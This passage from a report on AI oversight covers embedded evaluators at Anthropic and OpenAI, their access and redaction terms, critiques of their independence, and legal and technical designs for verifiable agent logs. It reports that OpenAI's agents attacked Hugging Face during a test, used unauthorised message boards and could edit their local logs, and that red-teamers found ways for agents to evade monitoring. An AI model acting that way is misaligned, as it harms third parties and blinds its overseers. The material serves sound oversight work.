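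Since that inquiry, two developers have agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work itself. Some of that material is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

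OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
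| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; conversations with researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
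| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests of the models' behaviour, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | What it learns as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.)

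Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Outside scrutiny is hardest to replace for such models, because they have no customers who could complain or refuse. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it will at least reach someone other than management.

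Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one engineer's mistaken remark. But when an event never reached the logs, an engineer's remark may be the only evidence that it happened. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

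METR has similar rights to describe the limits of its work, and it soon had to use them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the set categories that EconoTimes describes. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

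A reader of that assessment is in much the same position as someone who has the hash of a record but not the record. They know that evidence exists and that somebody has withheld it. They also know that METR has seen it, which is a real improvement on having only the company's word. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second independent reader would be most useful for evidence like that.

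### Who can send the evaluators home

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

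The third complaint is the most serious. METR could hire more people and tighten its rules on conflicts of interest, but it can't give itself a right to keep its access. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. A statute would give it much more, especially if Anthropic can narrow the access gradually without formally ending it.

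Gyges wrote the essay in September, before METR's staff arrived, so it is an argument about incentives rather than a judgment of their work. The November assessment partly supports both sides. METR published a conclusion that a company might have preferred to control, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could read.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. One way to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators would be to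 fund the evaluators through a levy on developers, distributed by a public body.

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

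The accord may also require less access than the word "auditor" suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that OpenAI's four assessors meet its commitments under the accord, as the company says they do. But he argues that the November terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. If both judgements are right, a company can keep to the accord while showing its auditors much less than its own staff can see.

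The most useful thing an insider can do for logging is look for activity that nobody records, which a hash tree can't expose. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every such run with its most capable models.

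An evaluator could run the same kind of test on a log. With an employee's access, the evaluator could start harmless agents by every route that staff use, including tests, training runs and personal experiments, and check which ones appear in the log. The evaluator should do this without warning, and repeat it whenever the company adds a new way to run agents.

### Putting the duty into law

A law could require a developer to keep logs and open them to a regulator, whether or not the developer wants to. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover record-keeping and log retention. The Act was amended in 2026, so anyone relying on those articles should take the start dates from the current text, not older summaries. In the United States, rule 17a-4 covers the records of broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities. A firm can choose between storage that nobody can alter and an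 audit trail that others can verify.

The audit trail is a better model for agent logs than unalterable storage, which preserves mistakes and prevents a company from deleting someone's personal data from a transcript if it later has to. With an audit trail, the company can delete the text but keep its hash, along with a signed note of who deleted it and why. As with certificate logs, someone outside the company still has to hold earlier hashes.

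Neither option reaches anything that stays out of the archive, such as a deal that a trader agrees on a private phone. A drafter therefore has to spend at least as much effort on what must enter the log as on how to protect it. The Hugging Face incident suggests several provisions:

1. The duty should cover every agent that runs on the company's machines, including those in tests and training. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face.

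2. The recorder should be out of the agent's reach. Some of OpenAI's agents could edit the logs inside their own working environments, but they recognised that OpenAI probably had another copy outside.

3. Every action should carry a time. The draft standard for agents' conversation records makes this optional, and the investigators lost part of their six days to the lack of it.

4. The company should keep records from training as well as from the incident itself. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so a two-month retention period would have begun erasing the origins of the July attack before the investigators arrived.

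5. Investigators should be able to search the whole archive themselves.

The last provision matters because sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose the tests had involved 30,000 agents and the company's search had picked out 1,200 of them. If an investigator read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the rest and found nothing suspicious, they could be 95% confident only that the search had missed fewer than about 290 agents. An investigator who could run the search would be left doubting only whether the archive was complete.

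An hourly tree head would also help with that, because the company would commit to a total number of entries before knowing whether anyone would investigate. The company might prefer to send the totals to a regulator or evaluator rather than publish them, since competitors could use them to see how busy its agents were.

### Penalties compared with refusal

A legal duty works by punishing the company after somebody discovers a violation. This is a different mechanism from the browser's, with different weaknesses:

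| | Refusal at the moment of use | Penalty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Chrome needed 1.9 milliseconds to check a connection's proof of logging | The Hugging Face findings came out 44 days after the last day they covered |
| Coverage | Only actions that need the gatekeeper | Any action the law names, including those inside a company |
| If the logger omits an entry | The action fails | Nothing happens unless somebody finds out |
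| If the logger writes a false entry | The action may succeed | Nothing happens unless somebody finds out |

Slow penalties are least adequate when the harm is irreversible. A fine can't recover a stolen dataset or recall a model that has copied itself to someone else's computer. But the threat of a later fine can influence what a company does today if it expects to operate for years. Penalties are more promising against an AI developer, which has a great deal to lose, than against an intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar.

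The effect of threatening a fine depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose an honest record of an incident would cost a developer €50 million in lost business. If the developer left the incident out of the log and was found out, it would lose the same business and also pay the fine. For honesty to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed €950 million if the chance of discovery were 5%, but only €50 million if it were 50%. Evaluators inside the company can raise that chance, so they and fines imposed from outside work much better together than either would alone.

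The law can also make discovery easier to act on by penalising a company for the missing record, whatever it contained. If a regulator has to prove what an absent transcript would have shown, the company benefits from destroying it. Chrome avoids this problem with certificate logs by treating almost every failure as deliberate. A fine for any unexplained gap would be harsh on a company whose disk had failed, but the company could protect itself by keeping a second copy.

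A developer could also build its own refusal point into the program that allocates computing time to agents. The program would start a run only after an outside log had returned a receipt for the run's number, its model and a hash of its instructions. This check would be as automatic as the browser's and would happen before the agent acted. The receipt would prove that the run had started but not what the agent did next, so the run would need further receipts at regular intervals to continue.

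The developer controls the program and can switch it off or bypass it. Outsiders would easily notice a long shutdown, because a company that usually registered 1,000 runs an hour would suddenly register none. A few secret runs would be harder to notice, and to find them an evaluator would need to compare the receipts with a record of the computing time that the machines supplied. If the machines supplied 10,000 hours and the registered runs account for 9,400, the company has to explain the other 600. If the developer rents its machines, the host's bill gives the evaluator a figure that the developer didn't produce, but a developer that owns its data centres can produce both figures itself.
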